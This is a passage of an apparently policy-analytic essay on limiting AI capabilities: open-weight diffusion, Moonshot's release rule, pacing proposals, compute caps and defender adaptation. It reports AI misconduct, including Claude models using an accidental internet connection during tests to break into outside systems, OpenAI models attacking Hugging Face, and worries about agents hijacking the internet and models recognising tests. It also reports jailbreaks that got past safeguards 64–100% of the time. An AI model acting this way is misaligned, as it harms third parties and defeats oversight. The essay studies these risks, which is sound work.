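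*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, reports that simple techniques got past the model's remaining safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards active. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this result. But the government institutes got similar results with Kimi K3, and AISI's testers reported that safeguards hardly hindered their work with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

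Publishing one model's weights also weakens the limits on other companies' models. An attacker can use whichever model helps most. Let *s*₀ again be the attacker's success rate with a closed model that has no limit and *s* the rate with the limit in place, and let *s*ₒ be the rate with the best open-weight model. The limit then reduces the attacker's success by

*s*₀ − max(*s*, *s*ₒ), or by nothing if *s*ₒ is at least *s*₀.

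Astra wrote 2.4% of the requested exploits with its default safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. If no other model could write any of them, the safeguards would reduce the share an attacker could get by almost 90 percentage points. If an open-weight model could write half of them without refusing, the reduction would be only 42 points. The safety tax on Astra's legitimate users would be the same in both cases.

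A limit on a closed model therefore loses much of its value when an open-weight model acquires the same skill. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models with similar abilities had arrived, and GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview used the delay to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind closed ones, one with the hacking ability Astra had in September 2026 would appear between January and April 2027.

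Cost is unlikely to delay attackers much longer. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, but attackers can rent it or pay a company that already runs the model. Although such companies can screen requests, attackers can look for one that doesn't.

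### Moonshot's release rule

Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Maier adds that Moonshot's test for K3.1 Pro was whether it remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot argued that dangerous abilities should spread gradually, so that defenders have time to respond.

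The rule covers only hacking. On Raschka's general index, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, so it would have failed a rule that required a three-month lag in general ability. Moonshot AI advertised the model as close to the best closed ones, with 65.7% on a test of coding agents, against 58.2% for Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. To satisfy the rule, Moonshot has to hold back hacking ability while it improves programming, a closely related skill, as fast as it can.

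AISI's comparison with Mythos 5 gives Moonshot's claim some independent support. K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released well over three months before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights. But the comparison covers only three simulated networks, and AISI published it after the weights were released. Governments would have had a better chance to influence Moonshot's decision if they had finished testing in the days between the launch of its service and the release of the weights, as they did with Kimi K3.

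A larger weakness is that the rule counts a closed model as public if anyone can buy access to it, even when its hacking skills are blocked for everyone but approved customers. If an open-weight model equals it three months later, ordinary users can get an AI to do much more than before, even though the frontier of what AI can do hasn't moved. A stricter rule, which K3.1 Pro would probably have failed, would compare the open-weight model with closed models as the public can use them, with safeguards in place.

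The rule also depends on a model's abilities on the day of its release, but others can train the model further. Such training can make a large difference. GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 without new pre-training, and Z.ai reported that it did more than twice as well on tests of exploiting flaws. A safety margin of three months could disappear if someone with enough computing power trained the published model on the skill its developer had tried to limit.

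Moonshot's rule depends on closed developers continuing to release their best models. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing whether to keep future frontier models internal. If both companies did so, the best public closed model would stop improving. Read strictly, the rule would then hold Moonshot's open-weight models at the same level of hacking ability, because a more capable model could not be three months behind a closed model that nobody had released.

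That outcome would become harder for Moonshot to sustain, because as its models got better at programming, it would have to remove more and more of the hacking ability that came with this. Moonshot could instead read "absolute frontier" to include private models. The two parts of the rule give the same result only while the best closed models are public. If OpenAI announced that an internal model was far ahead, Moonshot could publish the most capable hacking model available to anyone and still argue that it had not extended the frontier.

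A restricted release such as Mythos Preview's raises the same problem. Moonshot's published wording doesn't specify whether the three months begin when a few dozen approved companies get access or only when the general public does. In the first case, an open-weight model of equal ability may follow before most defenders have used either model. In the second, a closed developer can postpone the open-weight release by keeping its own model restricted.

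Moonshot also judges its own compliance, and other developers can ignore the rule. The least cautious developer with a strong model determines what attackers can download. If Moonshot waited and Z.ai did not, Moonshot would lose users and the public would be little safer.

### The case for openness

On 24 July 2026, Microsoft and other companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. It was signed by 235 companies, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The companies argued that closed models are not inherently safe, because they can be stolen or misused, or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. They also warned that a few closed models would become single points of failure and leave critical technology in the hands of a few providers.

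Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later that authoritarian governments might build stronger models than the United States, and that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He also wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He and the signatories disagreed most clearly about distillation. The signatories called it a widely used technique that policymakers should not confuse with theft, while Amodei wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

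Both sides had commercial reasons for their positions. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers that run them. Anthropic sells closed models and loses most if rivals can copy those models' answers. OpenAI's position was mixed. It had signed the letter by early August, but on 17 August its president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the frontier.

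In cybersecurity, open release also gives defenders tools. Z.ai argued that small security teams and developers of open source software should have advanced defensive tools instead of depending on a few closed developers. Moonshot made a similar point about old software that nobody has checked for years. A company can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send its code or a list of its weaknesses to anyone else.

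Strict limits on closed models strengthen this argument. If Astra refuses a defender's request, the defender can apply to Daybreak, prove their identity and wait, or they can download GLM-5.3. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it. If developers of closed models refuse too many requests, they lose these users and any chance to notice misuse among them. The limits may therefore create part of the demand for unrestricted open-weight models.

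Open release may not help defenders more than attackers. A defender who finds a flaw must still write a patch and get people to install it, while an attacker needs only one unpatched computer. Well-funded defenders gain less from release because they can often get approved access to better closed models. Small defensive teams gain more, and so do attackers whom developers of closed models would have turned away.

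Open weights help safety research more clearly. AISI uses them to study how models work internally. Many of the experiments on capability limits also depended on them, including Proud and Fram's attempts to make models unlearn Perl. Moonshot did not report whether further training restores the hacking ability it tried to remove from K3.1 Pro, but outsiders can now test this because the weights are open. No outsider could run that test on Astra without OpenAI's help.

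Much of this research doesn't require the newest weights, though, so releasing them some months later would preserve most of the benefit. The same is true of several of Mozilla's examples. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa use a model on their phones to identify diseased cassava plants, neither of which requires a model that can break into a company network.

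Concentration of power is harder to address with a delay. A customer of a closed developer depends on its prices, rules and decisions about when to withdraw a model. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model in this way, and customers' ability to switch to one limits what closed developers can impose. If frontier models stayed inside two companies, those companies' staff would have abilities that nobody else could use or examine. A long lead can therefore worsen the political problem of who benefits, even if it makes Bostrom's control problem easier.

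Amodei's concern about authoritarian governments is also about concentrated power, but it makes him want developers in democracies to be ahead. The value of shortening the leader's lead therefore depends partly on whether the leader would use the extra time for safety and whether others could hold it to account. Open weights do little for people who lack the chips to run them, so companies and governments that already have computing power reduce their dependence the most.

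### Which kinds of openness weaken which limits

Bostrom thought that openness about safety methods and about a developer's goals was probably good in both the short and the long term. He worried that openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the race when advanced AI was near.

The record since then supports the distinction for most safety methods. Anthropic explained how it had made its classifiers much cheaper to run, which gave other closed developers a less expensive way to protect their models. If rivals adopt the method, no developer has to accept the handicap alone. Safety methods that also make a model more useful, as InstructGPT's training did, are an exception. Publishing them helps every developer build a better product, so it can speed up the race.

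Bostrom's distinction between early and late openness works differently for weights than for ideas. A laboratory that has published its ideas for years can stop and keep its later discoveries secret. It can also stop publishing weights, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. As newer models surpass that model, it becomes less useful to rivals and has less effect on laboratories' leads. Its dangerous abilities remain, and the danger they pose falls only if defences improve.

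The table applies these distinctions to the different kinds of capability limit.

| What the developer makes public | Effect on leads | Limits it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods | Usually small, unless they also make models more useful | Few; details of a classifier may help some people evade it |
| Algorithms and training code | Helps every rival that has enough chips | None directly, but a closer race makes slow or expensive limits harder to afford |
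| A model that customers use through a service | Some, because rivals can train on its answers | Refusals and classifiers, when users find jailbreaks; the developer can repair them |
| Weights | Gives anyone who can run the model its full ability | Gates, classifiers, and limits on speed, tools and autonomy, which the new operator can ignore; refusals, which further training can remove; similar limits on closed models, once the published model has the same skill |
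| The dangerous data that a filter removed | Little | Filtering, because the data makes it easier to train the ability back in |

A developer that publishes a model's weights therefore relies mainly on data filtering and similar methods for protection, while publishing ideas mostly affects limits that reduce performance or take time. OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead would be harder to sustain if rivals knew all its research methods, but that knowledge wouldn't let them turn the monitoring off. Anyone with a model's weights can run it without monitoring, even if they don't know how its developer built it.

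The length of delay needed before release depends on the danger. In cybersecurity, each month can let defenders find and repair more flaws, so a rule like Moonshot's can reduce the harm a model does once its weights are released. Defenses against biological threats, such as new vaccines and better outbreak detection, take much longer than three months to develop and spread, so a short delay would do little to make weights with dangerous biological abilities safer to publish. For those abilities, the developer has to either remove the knowledge well enough that further training doesn't restore it or keep the weights private.

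## Agreements and rules that put rivals under the same limits

If all developers accept the same handicap, none loses its position, as Bostrom recognised. Suppose a leader is three months ahead of its rival and both adopt monitoring that needs 20% more computing power. If each company's capacity doubles every 5.4 months, both fall back by about 1.4 months and the leader is still three months ahead. Customers still lose whatever the limit takes away, so sharing it removes only the competitive disadvantage.

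The form of the limit affects who benefits. If an agreement caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model, the leader reaches the cap first and has to wait, so a rival three months behind catches up. Developers that are behind should therefore prefer a fixed cap, while leaders should prefer a rule that slows everyone by the same proportion.

### From conditional promises to treaties

The simplest arrangement is a promise that takes effect only if others make it too. A company might announce that it will accept a limit once every company within six months of the frontier agrees to the same limit. The company risks little, because it isn't bound unless its rivals agree. But a single refusal means the limit applies to no one, and a company that only wants to look careful can make the promise while expecting someone else to refuse. The clauses in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety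 policies have the opposite effect, since they let a company do less for safety when its rivals do less.

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which test results trigger a pause:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work too.
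4. Developers study the dangerous ability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume the paused work only after reaching agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of pausing. Developers could pause voluntarily, which would depend on public pressure, they could agree among themselves when to pause, or they could have one auditor test all their models. The law could also require both the tests and the pause.

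Under a binding version, OpenAI's warning in August 2026 that Astra might have critical hacking abilities could have required Anthropic to pause related work as well. A developer that reported a dangerous ability would then lose less than it does by pausing alone, because its rivals would have to pause too. It would still lose some time and income, so it would have a reason to test less rigorously. A single auditor for all the developers would reduce that temptation.

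A legal requirement also binds companies that would never accept limits voluntarily, but only those within the lawmakers' jurisdiction. An agreement between states can cover developers in several countries, provided each government can check that the others enforce it.

### The proposals of 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions react far too slowly to AI. He pointed out that models which could hardly program four years earlier now wrote most of the leading AI companies' code. On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*.

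In September, Amodei took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His reasons were recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

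Amodei thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers. He now believes that an extra year or two of work on alignment, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. By pacing he means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, without halting training. His plan has three steps:

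- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
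- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that this is possible and they can verify compliance.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with the heads of Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, so the Accord also covers today's models. The companies agreed to set up four layers of control:

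- internal controls that monitor what their models can do and how well aligned they are, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. In the one-page text, they say they are "committed to doing this" and accept that lawmakers might later make the steps compulsory. The Accord contains no penalties, no limit on the speed of development and no requirement to publish audit results.

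Trump called the Accord "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). His adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

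The Accord was still voluntary on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also set "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" and pace the development of frontier AI more generally. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

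Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points and adds that liability alone cannot ensure safety because the incentives are misaligned.

The proposed speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to help develop its successors. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei suggested that the law set this period at 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait as an experiment. Anthropic also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks.

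In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will follow once rapid self-improvement begins. Waiting 14 days for each generation would total 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

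### Why the Accord may not slow the race

Gan's model of three laboratories, which suggested that one careful laboratory achieves little alone, can also be used to compare the Accord with a common rule on speed. The model expresses danger as a cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers *H* by at least a certain amount, which Gan calls its hurdle. For laboratories that race, the hurdle is

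*r* + (*N* − 1)*r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount later profits, *κ* measures how much arriving early improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the industry could gain.

With Gan's numbers, impatience for profits (*r*) adds 0.25 percentage points to the hurdle. Each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it creates, which adds another 0.5 points, (*N* − 1)*r*. The contest for the prize, *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, adds 7.5 points, bringing the total to about 8.3%. When the probability of catastrophe is 75%, a racing laboratory will therefore accept an extra month's delay only if it lowers that probability by about two percentage points. A common rule removes the contest and the neglected danger from the calculation, so a reduction of 0.06 points is enough.

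The table shows what happens when some of these pressures are absent. The 37 months in the second row follow from Gan's formulas.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Time to finish | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
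| A common rule sets the share for everyone | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may delay them by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the contest alone lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction a common rule achieves. But if the laboratories already count all the danger they add, removing the contest lowers the risk only from 33% to 6%, or 39% of that reduction. The order of the two changes matters because a laboratory that counts only a third of the danger gives every private benefit of speed three times as much weight. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule.

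That percentage depends on Gan's assumptions. Gan set *κ* so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research, which meant the contest had to account for whatever the other pressures could not. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%. In that case, a common rule still lowers the risk from 25% to about 4%.

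The Accord leaves each laboratory free to choose its speed, so in the model it does not slow the race. Its audits could reduce risk by making laboratories do more safety work. If all three laboratories raised the share of computing power they use for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall to 54%. But they would also raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, because greater safety makes speed less dangerous. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%.

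A fall from 75% to 54% would still be a large improvement, slightly more than one laboratory achieves in the model by giving up almost all capability research on its own. But the Accord does not require a fivefold increase in safety spending. Audits might also help in a way that Gan's model leaves out, if an auditor or board committee finds a serious problem and persuades the company to stop.

### Limits that inspectors can and cannot check

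An agreement needs a limit that inspectors can measure. A cap on the computation used to train a model is a good candidate. The size of a training run is roughly

number of chips × operations per chip per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds.

Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ operations. A company with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second but running at 40% of that speed, performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and reaches the cap after 29 days. Inspectors can count the chips, compare them with sales records and read the electricity meters, since so many chips would need roughly 100 megawatts or more. A company hiding 10,000 of these chips would need more than nine months to reach the cap, which gives inspectors time to find them.

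However, the cap limits the computation that goes into a model, not what the model can do. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a company could legally train a model next year that would take twice the permitted computation today. So the agreement would have to lower the cap regularly. It would also have to count later training of the same model, since Z.ai greatly improved GLM-5.2 without any new pre-training.

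Gan's common rule is much harder to check. Suppose each company may use no more than 10% of its computing power for capability research. In reinforcement learning, much of the work is running the model on practice tasks, which looks the same from outside the data centre as running it for customers because the chips and electricity use may be identical. An evaluator inside the company could read the records of each job but would still have to decide what counts as capability research. A company could describe training an agent to follow instructions as safety research, even though it also makes the agent more useful, and an outside inspector could not reliably show that the company was wrong.

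Anthropic's waiting period falls between these examples. Embedded evaluators could confirm when training ended and see whether thousands of agents were using the new model to run experiments, but they would struggle to catch a researcher who asked the model a general programming question and used the answer in work on the next one. Better tools may help. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends developing verification technology faster for agreements between "mutually distrustful parties".

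### Penalties and competition law

If everyone keeps to the limit, each company's chance of winning the prize stays the same, so a company can still gain by advancing in secret. In Gan's model, a six-month head start over two equally matched rivals raises a company's chance of winning from 33% to 44%. If the prize were worth $100 billion, cheating would bring in about $11 billion on average. To deter it, the penalty would have to exceed about $42 billion if the chance of detection were one in four, but $12 billion would be enough if the chance were nine in ten.

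A regulator could instead order the cheater to stop work until its rivals had caught up. This would take away the advantage without the regulator having to estimate the value of the prize. But a company that expects to escape detection half the time would still gain on average, so the halt would have to last longer than the head start.

Competition law normally bars rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and an agreement to delay better products could appear to break that rule. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". A law firm that Gan cites says the Accord's regular meetings may raise the same concern, even though the companies have promised only safety controls.

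US antitrust law leaves rivals some room to cooperate. The Department of Justice assesses qualifying joint research and standard-setting under a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition instead of treating the agreements as automatically illegal. Gan's model supports treating safety and pacing standards differently from agreements on prices or output, but it does not prove that an exemption would be harmless. A law that sets the limit itself would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would be following a rule instead of making a private agreement. Having one auditor receive every company's test results would also help, since rivals would not need to exchange their plans directly.

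### Outsiders, secrecy and today's leaders

A limit on American companies does not slow Chinese ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best public closed models on Raschka's index when its weights came out, so a year's delay in the United States could put a Chinese developer in the lead.

According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports controls on chip exports, and Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which it considers the most important ingredient of frontier models. Noahpinion also recommends extending the American lead, partly to allow more time to manage risks.

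This is a good reply for limits that cause a delay shorter than the lead. The American lead is probably longer than 64 days if unreleased models are counted, but there is little evidence that it is long enough to cover the year or two Amodei wants. Export controls might lengthen it, although they could also make China less willing to accept a shared limit.

Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei describes, governance must extend beyond one coalition. It proposes a United Nations process on verification that draws on arms control experience, and an international body with authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Such a body could answer the objection in principle, but only if the United States and China both accepted inspections. So far, the White House has taken steps to set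 up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline can help the two governments recognise a shared danger, but it does not limit what their developers do.

Secret development is easier to detect when it needs a large data centre. Embedded evaluators could also notice an undeclared training run inside their host company. These checks would miss a small team that discovers a more efficient training method on a few hundred chips and keeps it secret, and no proposal convincingly solves this problem. The team could use the method immediately to build a stronger model within the cap, or wait until the agreement ended.

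Some critics fear that shared limits would protect the leading companies. Karpf points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. His objection applies strongly to the Accord, in which the companies choose their own controls. It applies less to a law written by legislators, particularly one with a fixed cap that lets followers catch up. But a proportional rule is designed to keep the companies in the same order, so a leader can accept it without losing its position, and followers can't use it to move up.

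Amodei argues that a leading company can also push its rivals towards better safety practices, because job candidates and customers come to expect them. He concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz thinks the safety benefit doesn't justify the acceleration. He considers even the practices Anthropic wants others to copy woefully inadequate, and he believes a company could encourage them from second place.

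No new agreement can control open-weight models that are already public. Governments could restrict future releases, require companies that rent out chips to screen their customers, and count further training of old weights towards a cap. But none of these measures limits what people can do with copies already on their own computers, and no proposal solves that problem.

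## Safety that does not depend on a weaker model

Rivals may never agree on common limits, but some ways of reducing risk leave a model's abilities intact. A developer can try to align a model so well that people can trust it with all its abilities. Governments and companies can strengthen society's defences before a dangerous ability spreads. A careful developer can also protect its lead to gain time for safety work.

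### Trusting a fully capable model

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the basis for the company's decision not to pause in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's wishes. Its first claim is that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", the skills they would need to do harm unnoticed. Several other claims are about alignment rather than ability. For example, Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models are severely misaligned in all situations without anyone having noticed.

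In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

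Their review was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing from it.

METR had reached a similar verdict in May about another danger, that AI might take over research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought too small and imprecise, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the company's evidence alone, but accepted it because other evidence showed that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do such research in key fields.

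A badly aligned model can be harmless if it is too weak to do much damage, but this protection disappears as models improve. The evidence for alignment then has to be convincing on its own, and METR did not find that evidence convincing. It may also be hard to tell when the protection has gone. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

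Alignment has already failed in less serious ways. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines the four tests in which Claude models used an accidental internet connection to break into outside systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation. Anthropic judged that the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt to hide what they did.

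Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the models did), found three of the four cases. It found the fourth, which dated from January, only in August. A later search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to break into anything, so the failure rate when it had the chance must have been higher than four in 481 million.

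Even a very low failure rate can be too high for a widely used model. If people give AI agents 100 million tasks a day and one in ten million ends in a serious break-in, there will be ten break-ins a day. Tests can't easily rule out such a rate. A model that fails each independent test with probability *p* passes *N* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, which falls to 5% when *N* is about 3/*p*. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in ten million, a developer would therefore need about 30 million tests without a failure.

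The model would also have to behave in the tests as it does in real use. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control. When a model scores well on alignment tests, outsiders can't easily tell whether training improved its alignment or only its test results.

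If developers could solve these problems, alignment could replace limits on what a model does by itself, such as a ban on internet access, but it could not replace limits on misuse. A model that follows instructions faithfully will also follow an attacker's, and if it learns to refuse them, the refusal is itself a capability limit. If the weights are openly released, anyone can fine-tune a well-aligned model to behave differently, so alignment protects only the people who run the model unchanged.

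### Preparing before an ability spreads

Defences outside the model can work no matter whose model an attacker uses. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call such measures adaptation. They describe harm from AI as a chain of events in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, and this causes an initial harm that has wider effects. Capability limits act on the first two steps, while adaptation takes those steps as given and tries to break the chain later.

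Suppose terrorists plan to use AI to attack a power grid. Countries may deter them by cooperating to trace and prosecute hackers. If the terrorists attack anyway, they may fail because the grid's operators have used AI to find and repair flaws in their software. If the attack succeeds, backup power can keep hospitals running, and engineers who have practised restarting the grid can restore it sooner. Bernardi and colleagues call these three kinds of measure avoidance, defence and remedy.

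They expect capability limits to become less practical as AI gets cheaper to develop, because governments would have to oversee smaller and smaller developers. An earlier paper, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), describes how this happens. Better chips and algorithms reduce the cost of training a model to a given level of performance. For one image classifier, it fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The same improvements let the biggest spenders train more capable models, so they usually reach a dangerous ability first and others follow.

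Pilz and colleagues call the time when few people have a new ability a "critical period". Society can use this time to prepare for the ability to spread. The leading developers can help by using their best models for defence, for example to find flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

Falling costs alone would leave a fairly long adaptation period. One company claimed in 2022 that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of what GPT-3 had cost to train two years earlier. At that rate, a model that costs $500 million to train today would still cost $5 million in four years. Open release shortens the period to months, because nobody has to repeat the training. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that AISI's estimate of open models' lag in hacking ability has fallen from six to ten months in 2025 to four to seven months.

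A cautious developer can't decide the length of the adaptation period alone, because the period ends when any developer releases a model with the same ability and no effective restrictions. A company one month ahead of a careless rival can give society only one month to adapt. Adaptation therefore depends partly on a lead, as Bostrom's handicap does, but flaws repaired during the lead stay repaired after it is gone.

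Withholding a model also has to delay attackers more than defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* treats the two delays separately and recommends that anyone who claims that withholding a model gains time name the groups affected, the substitutes each could use, and the protection that will be ready by a given date. A government's hackers might steal or build a similar model within weeks, while a small hospital waits six months for access. The restriction would then delay amateurs and the hospital but hardly affect the most dangerous attackers.

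### Early access for defenders

The clearest attempt to use an adaptation period has been in cybersecurity. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that Anthropic had discovered Claude Mythos's hacking ability by March 2026 and announced Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for defenders, in April. Defenders then had less than five months before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out.

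Whether a few months are enough depends on how fast defenders repair flaws. As an illustration, suppose an ability reaches open-weight models after six months. Until then, defenders repair the same share *r* of the remaining flaws each month, and no new flaws appear. After *t* months, a fraction (1 − *r*)^*t* of the flaws remains. An attacker may need only one of them. If a network started with ten such flaws, and each is equally likely to remain, the chance that at least one is still there is

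1 − [1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*]^10.

| Share of flaws repaired each month | Flaws left after 6 months | Chance that the network is still vulnerable after 6 months | The same chance after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | More than 99% | 96% |
| 20% | 26% | 95% | 51% |
| 30% | 12% | 71% | 13% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 15% | 0.2% |

If defenders repair 20% of the remaining flaws each month, they fix about three quarters of them in six months, but 95% of these networks are still vulnerable. Doubling the adaptation period lowers that figure to 51%. Doubling the repair rate to 40% a month instead lowers it to 38%, with no extra time. Early access is therefore worth much more if defenders also get help writing and installing patches. The flaws that defenders found through Project Glasswing remain dangerous until users install the repairs.

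The table assumes that all defenders can use the new ability from the first day. Suppose instead that an early-access programme covers the makers of 60% of the flawed software, who repair 20% of their remaining flaws each month. If attackers get the ability after six months, 56% of all flaws remain by then. A programme that covers 90% of the software leaves only 34%. Approving so many users might help attackers get the ability sooner, but even if they got it after four months, 47% of the flaws would remain, still fewer than under the narrower programme. The narrower programme leaves fewer flaws only if the wider one lets attackers get the ability in less than about three months. The narrower programme looks better if a few companies make most of the software that matters.

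Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues for wide access to the best closed models, with monitoring to catch abuse. He points out that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software, so they can check it before release. He adds that skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation without AI. Much of the defensive work he recommends is ordinary maintenance, such as replacing outdated programs and requiring a second proof of identity at login.

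Saxe also wrote, on 1 July 2026, that AI had so far mostly improved existing methods of attack and that no crisis had arrived. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face shortly afterward, which weakens this part of his case. His point about checking software before release still holds, but such checks don't help with old equipment that nobody updates.

### Proofs instead of patches

Defenders who use today's best model to search for flaws may miss some that next year's model will find. Formal verification avoids this problem by proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. If the proof is correct and its assumptions hold, even a much more capable attacker can't find an exception. Until recently, formal verification was too slow for most software. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

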